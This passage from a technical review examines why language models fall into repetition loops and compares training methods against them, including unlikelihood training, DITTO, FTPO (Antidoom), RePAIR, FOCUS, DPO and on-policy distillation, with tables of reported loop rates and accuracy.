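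The dilution matters most at the onset token, the only token with a strong push of its own in the example with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.999. GRPO divides that push by the length of the loop, so training discourages the onset token less when the loop is longer. The DPO loss sums log-probabilities without dividing by length, so it does not dilute the push in this way.

The DAPO paper reports that very long completions often contained gibberish and repeated words, and that GRPO's averaging did not penalise these effectively. Under GRPO, completion length and the entropy of the model's predictions both grew in a way the paper describes as unhealthy. Changing the averaging made training more stable, but accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose only from 41% to 42%. The paper does not report loop rates, so its evidence for an effect on loops is indirect.

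*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that DAPO's averaging consistently produced longer responses than GRPO's, and that longer responses were not necessarily more accurate. The results may be compatible. *HISPO* (2026) points out that DAPO gives longer-than-average responses more total weight, which strengthens both the penalty for long failures and the reward for long successes. Completions should get shorter if most of the long ones are loops and longer if most of them are correct.

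The name of DAPO's method, "token-level loss", is confusing because the reward still applies to the whole completion and only the averaging is over tokens. A "token-level" method can therefore penalise a failure of the whole output more strongly than a "sample-level" one. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, warns that papers and software libraries use the term in different ways, and advises readers to check whether long sequences get more total weight.

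Another problem is that a completion that reaches the length limit may be a sound solution rather than a loop. When DAPO excluded all such completions from the loss, accuracy rose from 30% to 36%. But this also excludes every loop that runs to the limit, so the model no longer learns from them. After another change to the method, DAPO added a penalty that rises from 0 at 16,384 tokens to 1 at 20,480, and accuracy rose from 38% to 41%.

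Liquid AI says it excludes overlong completions in its own reinforcement learning. If it did so throughout, its repetition penalty could only act on loops that ended before the length limit. OCR developers have less need to exclude overlong completions, because a page contains a limited amount of text and a transcription several times too long is almost certainly wrong. Liquid AI later adapted an existing method, Antislop, for reasoning models, using final token preference optimization (FTPO) to train only on the token where a loop begins.

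## Training at the token where the loop begins

FTPO is one of several methods that lower the probability of individual tokens. The best-known early one is unlikelihood training, which Welleck and colleagues proposed in 2019 alongside their criticism of the likelihood loss.

### Unlikelihood training and DITTO

At each position in a text, unlikelihood training adds a penalty on a set C of tokens that the model should avoid:

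L = −log P(y) − α · Σ log(1 − P(c)), summed over the tokens c in C

where y is the token that actually follows and α sets the strength of the penalty. In the simplest version, C contains every token that has already appeared in the passage, except y itself. The exception means that the loss does not penalise a repeat that belongs in the text.

Unlikelihood training pushes a token's score down with a strength equal to the token's probability. In the earlier example, the loop's onset token has a probability of 0.3 and each later token has a probability of 0.999, so unlikelihood training would push hardest on the tokens that keep the loop going. DPO pushes on the onset token with a strength of 0.7 and on each later token with a strength of 0.001.

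This only helps if the training text contains loops, and human writing rarely contains them. Welleck and colleagues therefore added a second version, in which the model reads 50 words of an article and continues for 100 words with greedy decoding. The loss then penalises every word in the continuation that belongs to a repeated run of words. They fine-tuned for only 1,500 updates, about half with this penalty and half with their earlier loss. The table shows the results on Wikipedia text under greedy decoding.

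| Training | Repeated four-word sequences | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 44.2% | 25.64 |
| Penalty on human text | 28.3% | 26.91 |
| Penalty on the model's own text | 13.7% | 25.42 |
| Both penalties | 5.8% | 26.72 |
| Human writing | 0.6% | – |

The penalty worked much better on the model's own text, and there it did not raise perplexity. Training the model on its own mistakes probably explains most of the difference, although the two versions also penalise different tokens. The second version also reduced repetition in GPT-2, from 50.6% to 4.2%.

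In a comparison using beam search, crowdworkers preferred the model with both penalties to the likelihood-trained one 82% of the time. When the likelihood-trained model used top-p sampling instead, the preference dropped to 59%, which was not statistically significant. A small group of language researchers still preferred the model with both penalties 83% of the time.

A model can also stop repeating itself without writing anything sensible. *Learning to Break the Loop* reports that continuations from the model with both penalties usually had little to do with the opening. One sample begins with a parliamentary debate in 1920 and ends up describing a railway "built in the United States outside the British Empire".

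That paper's own method, DITTO, doesn't need the model to generate any text. Xu and colleagues copy a sentence from the training data until it fills 1,536 tokens, then train with

L = −log(1 − |Pₙ − λ · Pₙ₋₁|)

where Pₙ is the probability of a token in the nth repeat and Pₙ₋₁ is its probability in the repeat before. With λ at 0.5, the loss is lowest when each repeat halves the token's probability. After 10,000 updates, half of them with the ordinary likelihood loss, repeated four-word sequences fell from 44.2% to 22.0% and repeated sentences from 14.5% to 2.9%. Perplexity fell too, from 25.7 to 24.3, though the extra likelihood training may account for some of that.

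Xu and colleagues also tried penalising a repeated sentence only when its probability was more than half that of the previous occurrence. The model then learned to give almost no probability to any repeated sentence. It repeated less, but its text resembled human writing less closely, because real text does repeat some things. With short training examples, in which the copied sentences filled only 150 tokens, the probability of repeating fell at first but rose again in longer loops. A method that trains on repeats may therefore need examples about as long as the loops it should prevent.

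### How Antidoom works

In Liquid AI's method, Antidoom, the model first answers hard mathematics and coding prompts at a low temperature until the software has collected 20,000 examples from loops. This took about an hour on eight GPUs for a 2.6-billion-parameter model.

For each loop, the software finds the onset token, keeps the text before it as the prompt and marks the token as rejected. It marks as chosen up to 20 other tokens to which the model assigned a high probability at the same position. The software filters out very short tokens and those without letters or digits, but it does not check whether a token leads to a correct answer.

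This selection fits the case Pipis and colleagues analysed, where a model gives restating a probability of 0.3 and each of five possible next steps 0.14. Training could make each of the five more probable than restating without teaching the model which one is right. Greedy decoding would then pick one of the steps instead of restating, but the model might still end up in a loop later if that step is wrong.

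A few common words start many of the loops. In an early version of the company's LFM2.5-2.6B model, "the" started 11.4% of them, "So" 4.5%, "Alternatively" 3.2% and "Wait" 2.6%. These words also have legitimate uses ("Wait" can introduce a correction), and Liquid AI found that suppressing such words too strongly made reasoning worse. The software therefore rebalances the examples before training so that a few tokens don't dominate either side.

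The model then trains on these examples with FTPO, usually for at most one pass and with LoRA. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, developed this loss to remove clichés from fiction, such as the name "Elara", which one Gemma model used about 85,500 times as often as human writers. For a rejected token r and a chosen token c, the main term is

ln(1 + exp(m − (s_c − s_r)))

where s_c and s_r are the model's scores for the two tokens, and m is a margin, 2 by default. The loss is a weighted average of this term over the chosen tokens. If the rejected token has a probability of 0.30 and a chosen one has 0.14, the difference in scores is ln(0.14/0.30), or −0.76, and the term is about 2.8. Once a chosen token overtakes the rejected one, its weight starts to shrink. The weight reaches zero when the chosen token leads by 2, which makes it about 7.4 times as probable.

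Two more terms limit how far the model moves from its original scores:

L_target = average of max(|s − s_ref| − τ, 0)² over the chosen and rejected tokens

L_other = average of (s − s_ref)² over all other tokens

The logits of the chosen and rejected tokens can move by up to τ without a penalty, while any movement in the other tokens' logits is penalised. Penalising changes in probability instead would work less well, because lowering the probability of a very likely token raises the probabilities of the others, and the penalty would then apply to those unrelated tokens.

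Paech and colleagues tested these safeguards on the clichés. With the default settings, training removed 84.5% of the unwanted phrases and left writing quality almost unchanged, at 67.9 out of 100. Without the cut-off at the margin, it removed 98.2%, but quality fell to 19.6.

In the last step of Antidoom, Liquid AI stops training early, when the chosen tokens beat the rejected one in 35% of the training examples. Training to this point typically reduced loop rates from 20–30% to 1–2%, while longer training tended to damage the model and often created new loops.

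The company does not explain why loops nearly vanish even though the rejected token still wins in most of the training examples. Small changes earlier in an answer may keep the model from reaching a point where a loop is likely to start. Training may also make the later repeats less probable, because the weights that raise the probability of the onset token probably raise theirs too.

### What the method achieved

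In Liquid AI's tests of its own method, the loop rate of the early LFM2.5-2.6B model fell from 10.2% to 1.4%. The rate for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B fell from 22.9% to 1% under greedy decoding. Test scores rose for both models. The company doesn't state how many completions it tested.

Liquid AI attributes the higher scores entirely to the reduction in looping, since the training examples teach no mathematics or coding. This is plausible, and the scores at different temperatures support it. Before training, the LFM model scored better at higher temperatures, where it looped less. After training, both models did best near greedy decoding and worse at a temperature of 1. So the common advice to run reasoning models at a higher temperature may partly be a way to avoid loops.

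When Lazaridis and colleagues edited neurons in the larger Gemma models, endless self-correction often replaced the exact loops. The higher scores also make that outcome less likely here, because endless self-correction should have kept scores low. Measuring how often outputs terminate would test this more directly.

After one round of Antidoom removes some loops, others may start at different tokens, so Liquid AI recommends repeating the whole procedure with newly collected examples.

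A second developer has used FTPO to reduce looping in much larger models, so the method can help more than just small reasoning models. In *Jais 3*, the preference-training stage was FTPO, based on Liquid AI's recipe. The developers used the same loss and optimizer settings for all six models.

There is less evidence that FTPO works better than DPO against loops. Paech and colleagues compared the two methods on clichés, using each to train a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on the same single-token examples.

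| Training | Phrases to remove | Share removed | Writing quality | Quality of long stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 67.8 | 51.3 |
| FTPO | 2,000 | 92.4% | 68.9 | 47.5 |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 83.4% | 67.5 | 52.3 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82.0% | 63.0 | 36.6 |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81.4% | 54.6 | 26.9 |

Both methods trained on one token at a time, so that cannot explain why DPO did more damage than FTPO. Paech and colleagues attribute the difference to FTPO's limits on how far the scores can move. Strengthening DPO's limit by raising β from 0.1 to 1 reduced the damage, but DPO then removed fewer phrases. Samuel Paech, who led this work, also wrote Liquid AI's post, so both sets of results come from FTPO's inventor.

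### A test by an outsider

An independent run had a less favorable result for the loop rate but confirmed the improvement in accuracy. *qwen35-9b-antidoom-qlora*, by the Hugging Face user jiguack, describes training Qwen3.5-9B on 5,361 FTPO examples. In the first test, on 100 mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 61% to 75%, but 70 of those problems turned out to have supplied training examples.

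On August 31, 2026, jiguack published new measurements on 153 problems that had supplied no training data. The gain was almost the same as before, from 54.2% to 68.0%. The table includes runs with a longer token limit and with a mild repetition penalty of 1.10.

| Method | Token limit | Correct answers | Loop rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8k | 54.2% | 48.4% |
| Repetition penalty | 8k | 63.4% | 12.4% |
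| FTPO | 8k | 68.0% | 19.6% |
| FTPO and penalty | 8k | 69.9% | 7.2% |
| None | 32k | 72.5% | 57.5% |
| FTPO | 32k | 86.9% | 34.0% |
| FTPO and penalty | 32k | 85.0% | 16.3% |

The penalty-only run used a different memory setting from the other runs, but this hardly affected the untrained model, which scored 55.6% with it.

FTPO left far more loops here than the 1% Liquid AI measured in Qwen3.5-4B. The two tests used different models, prompts and amounts of training data, and their detectors may differ too. Some of the loops jiguack describes are long cycles of rechecking an answer, which an exact-match detector could easily miss. In one case, the untrained model went through the same 228-word cycle 71 times.

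The reduction is much too large to be chance. With the 32k limit, FTPO stopped the model from looping on 46 problems and made it start looping on 10. The average answer became almost half as long. Accuracy alone understates this benefit, because in 18 cases the model without FTPO found the right answer and then kept checking it until it ran out of tokens.

With the 8k limit, the repetition penalty left fewer loops than FTPO but also produced fewer correct answers, so comparing loop rates alone would have favoured the less accurate method. By jiguack's count, the penalty fixed 21 answers and broke 10, while FTPO fixed 26 and broke 5. This makes sense if a penalty also suppresses repeats that a solution needs, whereas FTPO mainly changes the token chosen at the start of a loop.

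The accuracy gain of nearly 14 points is also larger than the variation jiguack observed between training runs. Two runs with identical settings and the same random seed scored 66% and 72% on the 100-problem test.

The recommended model went through three rounds of training, each aimed at a different kind of loop. With the 8k limit, a single round on all the examples worked as well if it was long enough. That round continued until the chosen tokens won in 80% of the examples, far beyond Liquid AI's 35%, without obvious harm. The need to stop early may therefore depend on the model and the data. With the 32k limit, a shorter round scored only slightly higher than the longer one, solving 26 of 30 problems instead of 25.

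### RePAIR trains on what follows the onset

Lee and colleagues found that replacing two tokens where a loop begins prevents most loops in an uncompressed model. They based a training method, RePAIR, on this result to repair their pruned models. The pruned model writes a text that loops. The software cuts the text at the first repeat, and the original, unpruned model continues from there. This produces two continuations of the same text, one with a loop and one without.

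For each continuation, the software computes the average loss per token from the onset to the end:

ℓ = −(1/T) · Σ log P(token), over the T tokens of the continuation

With ℓ⁺ for the good continuation and ℓ⁻ for the loop, the RePAIR loss is

L = max(0, m + ℓ⁺ − ℓ⁻)

It reaches zero when the loop's average loss exceeds the good continuation's by the margin m.

RePAIR is described in its paper as supervision at the onset, but its loss depends on averages over all the tokens in the good text and the loop. Suppose the average negative log-probability is 3 nats per token for the good text and 0.1 for the loop, where the model gives each repeat a high probability, and m is 1. If the good text stays at 3, the loop has to reach 4 nats per token before the loss is zero. In a loop of 60 tokens, adding 6 nats to the onset token alone raises the average by only 0.1. To reduce the loss much further,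 training has to make the later repeats less probable or the good continuation more probable. RePAIR can therefore reduce both the chance of entering a loop and the chance of staying in it.

Lee and colleagues also trained a model with DPO on the same pairs. Repeated six-token sequences made up 6.6% of the text after ordinary fine-tuning, 3.5% after DPO and 3.0% after RePAIR. They take RePAIR's lower rate as evidence for corrections at the onset of the loop. However, the two continuations in each pair are identical up to the onset, so DPO's training signal also starts there. RePAIR also divides by length, uses a margin and has no reference model, and any of these could explain the small difference. Its perplexity was slightly higher than DPO's, at 23.7 compared with 23.3.

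### FOCUS needs no looping examples

FOCUS changes how a pruned model learns from the original. Ordinary distillation minimises

Σ q(v) · log(q(v) / p(v)), summed over all tokens v

at each position, where q is the original model's probability and p is the pruned model's. FOCUS multiplies each term by a weight:

w(v) = q(v)^β + (1 − q(v))^γ

The weight is close to 1 when the original model assigns a token a probability near 0 or 1, and smaller for probabilities in between.

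Lee and colleagues designed FOCUS to keep probability away from very unlikely tokens, but their own derivation makes it doubtful that it does. They show that FOCUS is equivalent to ordinary distillation towards a different target, in which each token's probability is q(v) · w(v), rescaled to sum to one. Suppose the original model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. With both exponents at 15, the value the researchers use for β, the target becomes 0.44, 0.20 and 0.36. The top token loses probability and the least likely one gains the most. A token with almost no probability under the original model also gets at least as much probability as before.

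FOCUS may instead work by keeping alternatives available, which makes a loop easier to leave. Two of the researchers' measurements fit this. The number of candidates for top-p sampling rose from 148.6 with ordinary distillation to 202.1 with FOCUS. When they repeated a sentence ten times, the probability of continuing the repetition also rose more slowly with FOCUS. The flattening has a limited effect, though, because FOCUS gives little total weight to positions where the original gives no token a high probability. In the example, the average weight at such a position is 0.06, compared with 0.86 where the original gives its top token a probability of 0.99.

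### Fewer loops at a cost in perplexity

Lee and colleagues compared these methods on two pruned Llama models, using top-p sampling and 1,000 openings from Wikipedia articles. They used only the version of unlikelihood training that works on example text, because the other version needs too much memory for large models.

| Training | Loop rate, 8B | Perplexity, 8B | Loop rate, 13B | Perplexity, 13B |
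|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 7.3% | 21.69 | 1.13% | 13.90 |
| With unlikelihood | 5.37% | 21.67 | 1.50% | 13.90 |
| With DITTO | 5.27% | 22.07 | 1.30% | 14.19 |
| With RePAIR | 2.23% | 22.05 | 0.50% | 13.95 |
| FOCUS | 1.73% | 22.32 | 0.13% | 15.41 |
| FOCUS with unlikelihood | 0.77% | 23.20 | 0.07% | 15.74 |
| FOCUS with DITTO | 0.50% | 22.88 | 0.03% | 15.85 |
| FOCUS with RePAIR | 0.57% | 23.12 | 0.00% | 15.50 |

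Unlikelihood training and DITTO removed about a quarter of the loops in the smaller model and none in the larger one. RePAIR removed more than half in both models. FOCUS removed even more, without using negative examples. The best combinations differ by less than one text in a thousand, which is too little to rank them.

FOCUS also outperformed distillation in other pruned models. Loops fell from 6.7% to 0.9% in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and they fell from 10.6% to 2.2% in a Llama model of the same size with fewer layers. RePAIR also needs relatively little data, since about 4,000 pairs worked nearly as well as the full 12,000.

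It is less clear whether FOCUS improves the text overall. A language model judging pairs of outputs preferred FOCUS and ordinary distillation equally often, in 40.1% of cases each, with ties in the rest. The judge had instructions to penalise loops heavily, and FOCUS produced far fewer of them, so FOCUS may have made some of the texts without loops slightly worse. Adding RePAIR to FOCUS gave a modest advantage, 41.4% to 36.0%.

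The rise in perplexity also shows why ordinary likelihood training would not arrive at the same solution. In the larger model, FOCUS raised perplexity from 13.90 to 15.41, which adds about 0.10 nats per token to the loss. It removed loops from about 1% of the 100-token outputs. By the earlier formula, preventing that many loops lowers the loss by only about 0.0001 nats per token, a thousandth of the increase. A developer may gladly accept that trade-off, but training only to minimise the likelihood loss would favour lower perplexity over fewer loops.

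## Does loss granularity explain the results?

FOCUS removed most loops with a loss on single tokens, and FTPO did nearly as well in some models by training on one token per loop. Both results count against Dharma-AI's conjecture that loops survive SFT because its loss works token by token, though a more careful version of the conjecture is harder to dismiss.

### A version that could be true

The SFT token losses add up to the negative log-probability of the whole completion, so it makes no difference whether the SFT loss is defined per token or per completion. This holds because the logarithm turns a product into a sum. It would not hold for a loss of 1 − P, where P is the probability of the token or completion being scored. That loss could still train the model if applied to each token separately, but it would have almost no effect if applied to a whole answer of 1,000 tokens with a probability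 of 0.99 each. The gradient for every token would then be proportional to the probability of the whole answer, which is only about 0.00004.

We can therefore say that a loss scores the completion as a whole if a single number, computed from the completion, scales the gradients on all its tokens' logits. In DPO that number is the factor σ(−βm), and in reinforcement learning it is the advantage. SFT has no such number, because the gradient on each token's logit depends only on that token's probability.

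The strongest form of the conjecture is that a loss with a shared number removes more loops than one without it, given the same text, good and bad examples, and amount of training. This could be true because every token in a loop is probable after the tokens before it, and the fault shows only in the finished output.

### Four changes in one stage

Cardoso and colleagues' DPO stage changed the unit, the use of bad examples, the source of the text and the amount of training all at once. Each change suggests a different explanation for the drop in loops:

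- If the unit matters most, methods that train single tokens should leave most loops in place.
- If bad examples matter most, training on good answers alone should do little, whoever wrote them.
- If the model's own text matters most, training on it should reduce loops even when nothing marks any of it as bad.
- If the extra training matters most, the same number of additional SFT updates should work as well as DPO.

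The table sorts the methods from earlier sections by these four ingredients.

| Training | Unit | Bad examples | Model's own text | Extra training or data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More passes over fewer solutions | Token | No | No | No | Finished answers: 24% → 89% |
| FOCUS | Token | No | No | No | Loops: 7.3% → 1.7% |
| Unlikelihood on human text | Token | Yes | No | No | Repeated four-word sequences: 44.2% → 28.3% |
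| Unlikelihood on the model's text | Token | Yes | Yes | Yes | Repeated four-word sequences: 44.2% → 13.7% |
| FTPO, LFM2.5-2.6B | Token | Yes | Yes | Yes | Loops: 10.2% → 1.4% |
| RePAIR | Text after the onset | Yes | Bad examples only | Yes | Loops: 7.3% → 2.2% |
| DPO, LFM2.5-1.2B | Completion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Loops: 15.0% → 4.3% |
| DPO, gemma-3-4b-it | Completion | Yes | Mostly other models' | Yes | Loops: 16.1% → 4.0% |
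| Reinforcement learning, LightOnOCR | Completion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Loops: 1.14% → 0.50% |

The first two rows have none of the four ingredients, so no ingredient is necessary in every case. The first row is also plain likelihood training, so the likelihood loss can sometimes repair a failure of the whole output. In Pipis and colleagues' puzzle, ordinary next-token training on walks in which revisits were discouraged also removed the loops under greedy decoding.

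FTPO's result shows that a loss on one token can be enough. The software finds that token by looking at the finished completion, so a person or program still has to recognise the loop as a whole. But this happens while preparing the data. Once the software has marked the onset token, the loss does not depend on the rest of the completion.

The table cannot separate the remaining ingredients. Every method that trains on a model's own text also uses bad examples and extra training.

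### Comparisons that change fewer things

Lee and colleagues compared three distillation losses, ordinary distillation, ToDi and FOCUS, on the same pruned Llama model with the same examples. All three losses are computed token by token, and none uses bad examples or text generated by the pruned model. ToDi, which mixes two versions of the KL divergence, left loops in 6.7% of outputs, only slightly fewer than ordinary distillation and about four times as many as FOCUS. Losses with the same granularity can therefore differ greatly in how many loops they leave.

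*Aletheia* (2026) separates the effect of bad examples from that of training on the model's own text, though it studies models that check code rather than repetition loops. It compares SFT with RAFT, which trains on the good answers that the current model writes. RAFT's lead over SFT shrank from 13.6% to 8.6% as the models grew from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. A third method, which kept the bad answers but used text that came only partly from the current model, beat RAFT at every size. Bad examples apparently helped more than having all the text come from the current model. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) goes further and trains with only one half of the DPO loss at a time, but it scores the models on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following.

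For loops, there is some evidence that the bad examples need not come from the model. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) ran DPO on data in which text repeated 2, 4, 8 or 16 times. The regular counts suggest that the researchers constructed the repeats. Repetition fell from 13–30% to zero on one type of request, from 60% to 2% on another and from 45% to zero on a third. Examples with 8 or 16 repeats worked best. The tests had only 25 to 30 cases per type, so a rate of 2% would be less than one case. The researchers presumably ran each case several times, and repeated runs of one case are less independent than runs of different cases.

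DPO on loops can also teach the model to write less, because a loop is nearly always longer than a good answer. This side effect is easy to mistake for a fix for the looping itself. In *One Byte, One Token*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) converted a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to read and write single bytes, then tried to train away its repetition. The rejected answer was longer in 99% of their pairs, with a median of 4,918 bytes against 634 for the chosen answer. They divided the log-probabilities by length to compensate.

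The first round of DPO cut the share of bad samples (those that repeated heavily or hit the length limit) from 11.9% to 7.7%, but accuracy on school mathematics fell from 97.7% to 80.7%. Adding a round of SFT on the model's own correct answers before DPO brought accuracy back to 92.7%. A later round reduced bad samples to 0.2%, mostly because the model had almost stopped reasoning, with fewer than 60 characters of reasoning in 211 of 252 answers. Zhang and colleagues then changed their rules for choosing pairs so that the two answers in each pair were as close in length as possible.

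Cardoso and colleagues' pairs probably have the same imbalance wherever the rejected output is a loop. The models' scores make it unlikely that they stopped transcribing altogether, but a slight tendency to stop early could explain part of the drop in loops.

### SFT and DPO on the same repaired answers

In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran SFT and DPO on the same answers. They started with about 767,000 repetitive answers to instructions. In each answer, software found the repeated ending and kept one copy of the repeated passage. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model then wrote a new continuation, with instructions not to repeat the opening and a target length of 80–120% of the original.

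Filtering left 755,920 pairs. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model with SFT on the repaired answers, with DPO on the pairs, or with SFT followed by DPO. They also ran all three in the opposite direction, to make the model more repetitive. The table shows the share of three-character sequences in the model's output that are repeats, and the average probability the model assigns to repetitive answers in a test set.

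| Training | Updates | Repeated sequences in output | Probability of repetitive answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on repaired answers | 600 | 0.372 | 0.920 |
| DPO, repaired answer chosen | 60 | 0.434 | 0.885 |
| SFT, then DPO, repaired | 600 + 60 | 0.565 | 0.596 |
| SFT on repetitive answers | 100 | 0.723 | 0.968 |
| DPO, repetitive answer chosen | 60 | 0.403 | 0.918 |
| SFT, then DPO, repetitive | 100 + 60 | 0.942 | 0.967 |

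SFT on good answers alone produced the least repetitive output, which the conjecture would not predict. But SFT had ten times as many updates as DPO and a learning rate 20 times as high. The two DPO runs from the base model barely differed, and the one trained to prefer repetition repeated slightly less than the other. DPO probably changed the model too little in 60 updates to show its effect on repetition.

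The run that added DPO to SFT is more informative. DPO lowered the probability of repetitive answers from 0.920 to 0.596, as its loss rewards, but repetition in the model's own output rose from 0.372 to 0.565. Scoring whole completions and including bad examples were not enough to reduce repetition here. The bad examples came from a fixed collection, so they may not have included the loops this model tended to produce after SFT. The examples were also similar in length, so shorter answers would have lowered the loss less.

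These figures are not loop rates. Ordinary English repeats sequences such as "the" and "ing", and longer texts repeat them more, so the DPO stage could have raised the figure by making answers longer. Wang and colleagues also did not run a repetition detector on the repaired answers or include the untrained model for comparison in their results for the final models.

They instead conclude from the experiment that SFT rewrites the internal patterns behind repetition, while DPO mostly changes how the model uses them. On their measure of overlap with the base model's patterns, where 1 means no change, the model scored 0.71 after SFT on repaired answers and 0.92 after DPO. The learning rates may explain much of this difference. The learning rate multiplied by the number of updates was 200 times as large for the SFT run, so it is unsurprising that SFT changed the model more.

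### Token-by-token training on the model's own text

On-policy distillation comes closest to isolating the effect of the model's own text. A student model writes an answer, and a teacher model scores each token with

log P_teacher(token) − log P_student(token)

where both models read the student's text up to that point. Training raises the probability of tokens with a high score relative to those with a low one. As *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, adding up the token-level divergences gives exactly the divergence between the two models over whole sequences, so here too the token and sequence versions of the objective are the same.

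The method trains the student on its own mistakes, which removes the mismatch between training and use. Yet repetition loops became much more common in several experiments, which suggests that the mismatch is not their main cause.

In *Demystifying OPD*, Luo, Chuang and colleagues (2026) trained three student-teacher pairs on mathematics. They counted an answer as repetitive if its last 10,000 characters compressed more than tenfold. At first, accuracy improved and almost no answers were repetitive. Then, within about 30 updates, the repetition rate jumped to 30–60%, and nearly every answer the students wrote in training ran to the length limit. *SimpleOPD* (2026) also reports rising repetition, including in a 35-billion-parameter student.

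On-policy distillation does not increase severe repetition with every pair of teacher and student models. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found no severe repetition before or after training in one pair, while the student's accuracy rose from 20.9% to 37.1%. In another pair, the share of the student's answers with severe repetition rose from 4.2% to 38.0%, although the teacher's answers never had any.

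A teacher that never loops by itself can still continue a loop that a student started. In a test reported in *Mismatch Matters* (2026), researchers cut off students' answers 200 tokens after repetition began and had the teacher continue them. The teacher kept the loop going in 93% of cases. Repetition reinforces itself even in the model that is supposed to correct the students.

Suppose the student enters a loop with probability 0.3 and then gives each of the next 2,000 tokens a probability of 0.999, while the teacher's corresponding probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9999. The token that starts the loop scores −1.1, and the later tokens score about +0.0009 each, or +1.8 in total, so the whole loop scores +0.7. Summing the scores over the whole completion would therefore still favour the loop. Correcting this would require a score that penalises repetition, and scoring whole completions instead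 of tokens does not add that penalty.

Some of the long answers have a simpler cause, which is a mismatch in end tokens. *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (2026) points out that a base student and a fine-tuned teacher may use different tokens to end an answer. The teacher then gives the student's end token a low score, and training gradually stops the student from ending its answers. Treating the two tokens as one restored normal lengths. The same mismatch may have contributed to the collapse of Cui and colleagues' pair, which also combined a base student with a fine-tuned teacher and had 99.4% of its answers reach the length limit.

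Details of the loss also matter. *When Clipping Reverses Correction* (2026) studies a version of the loss that caps extreme values, a common way to keep training stable. At the first copy of a repeated passage, the student trained this way was less likely than its teacher to leave the repetition.

Ordinary SFT was part of the remedy. Luo and colleagues reduced the repetition by mixing in SFT on complete, good solutions and limiting how far the student could move from a reference model. Cui and colleagues found that it helped to do a round of SFT before distillation and to leave out answers that reached the length limit.

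### Other shapes of token loss

The likelihood loss is only one way to score a token. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, tested a family of alternatives:

loss = (1 − p^α)/α

where p is the probability of the correct token. As α approaches zero, this becomes the usual −log p. With α = 1 it is 1 − p, and the push on the correct token's score is p(1 − p) instead of 1 − p. A token with a probability of 0.14 then gets a push of 0.12, where the likelihood loss would give it 0.86. Training mostly ignores tokens that the model finds very unlikely.

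The loss with α = 1 helped considerably in mathematics, where the models already knew a lot. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 32.8% over five tests with α = 1 and 17.0% with the likelihood loss. The two losses performed similarly in medical reasoning, and the likelihood loss was better on unfamiliar visual word puzzles. The main experiments measured accuracy rather than repetition. Termination rates would help show whether some of the gain in mathematics came from finishing more answers, as it did in Kopiczko and colleagues' experiments.

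The new loss could also make loops worse. In Pipis and colleagues' example, a model trained with the likelihood loss gives a probability of 0.3 to restating a fact and 0.14 to each of five possible next steps. With α = 1, the new loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the most common option, restating. The model would then loop even when sampling at temperature 1. Whether this happens in practice would depend on how often the model is that unsure.

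### Do better models loop more because they write more?

Qwen2.5-VL-3B's loop rate rose after SFT. Dharma-AI argues that this happened because SFT taught the model to write longer, more structured text, which gave loops more chances to start.

Cardoso and colleagues' timings allow a rough check of whether longer output explains the extra loops. The model's average time per page rose from 1.50 to 1.88 seconds, or about 25%. If the model had written 25% more text with the same risk of a loop at each token, the number of looping pages would have risen from three to about four, but it rose to 16.

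Even the 25% probably overstates how much longer normal transcriptions became, because loops take time too. If a normal page takes 1,000 tokens and time is proportional to the number of tokens, the 13 additional loops, at 8,192 tokens each, would account for about 70% of the increase, and the other transcriptions would have grown by only about 8%.

The timings are inconclusive. Part of the time per page is spent processing the image, so the amount of text may have grown by more than 25%. The original loop rate could have been as high as 1.8%, and a 25% increase from there would give about 11 looping pages, not so far from 16. The original model may also have skipped a few difficult pages that the fine-tuned one tried to transcribe in full, without this noticeably changing the average time.

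The company could test its explanation with outputs it already has. For example, it could take the transcriptions that haven't looped by token 500 and measure the share that start to loop in the next 100 tokens, both for the original model and for the fine-tuned one. If the explanation is right, the two shares should be about equal, and the extra loops should start at lengths that the original model rarely reached. If the fine-tuned model's share is higher, SFT has made a loop more likely to start at a given token. The loop in the court gazette began right after two heading lines, so at least some loops don't need a long output.

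If longer outputs turn out to explain the rise, the result for Qwen2.5-VL-3B no longer supports the conjecture about granularity, because any training that lengthened the model's outputs would have had the same effect, whatever the unit of its loss.

### Learning errors and repetitive data

Pipis and colleagues' account of learning errors explains more of the results than loss granularity does. It explains why small students loop more than their teachers, why most models loop more on hard problems, and why the same likelihood loss removes loops when the next step is easy to learn. It also fits the success of FTPO and DPO, which can make the easy repeat less probable than the alternatives.

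Bachmann and Nagarajan's explanation gives some support to Dharma-AI's suspicion of token-by-token training. They introduced the hard puzzle in earlier work and also studied why next-token training fails on it. During training, the model always sees the correct path so far, so it can easily read each step after the junction off the list of connections. It learns those steps early and never works out which path to take at the junction. However, this failure arises because training supplies the correct earlier tokens, and it could still do so if the loss scored the answer as a whole.

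Repetition in the training data explains other results, such as the large difference in how often Llama 2 models repeated themselves after fine-tuning on Alpaca and on Wikipedia text with the same loss. In OCR, tables and dotted lines give a model plenty of repetition to learn from. But cleaning the data is unlikely to be enough, because LightOnOCR still looped after its developers removed repetitive transcriptions.

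### An experiment that would decide

A direct test of the conjecture would vary only the unit of the loss and the use of bad examples. Researchers would sample several transcriptions of each page from the fine-tuned model and keep the pages with at least one looping transcription and two good ones. They would cut each looping transcription to the length of a good one, so that the model could not improve just by writing less.

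For each token, let a be the logarithm of the ratio between its current probability and its probability before this stage, and let A be the sum of a over the completion. The losses would be

| | Good completion | Bad completion |
|---|---|---|
| Judged by token | −Σ log σ(βa) | −Σ log σ(−βa) |
| Judged as a whole | −log σ(βA) | −log σ(−βA) |

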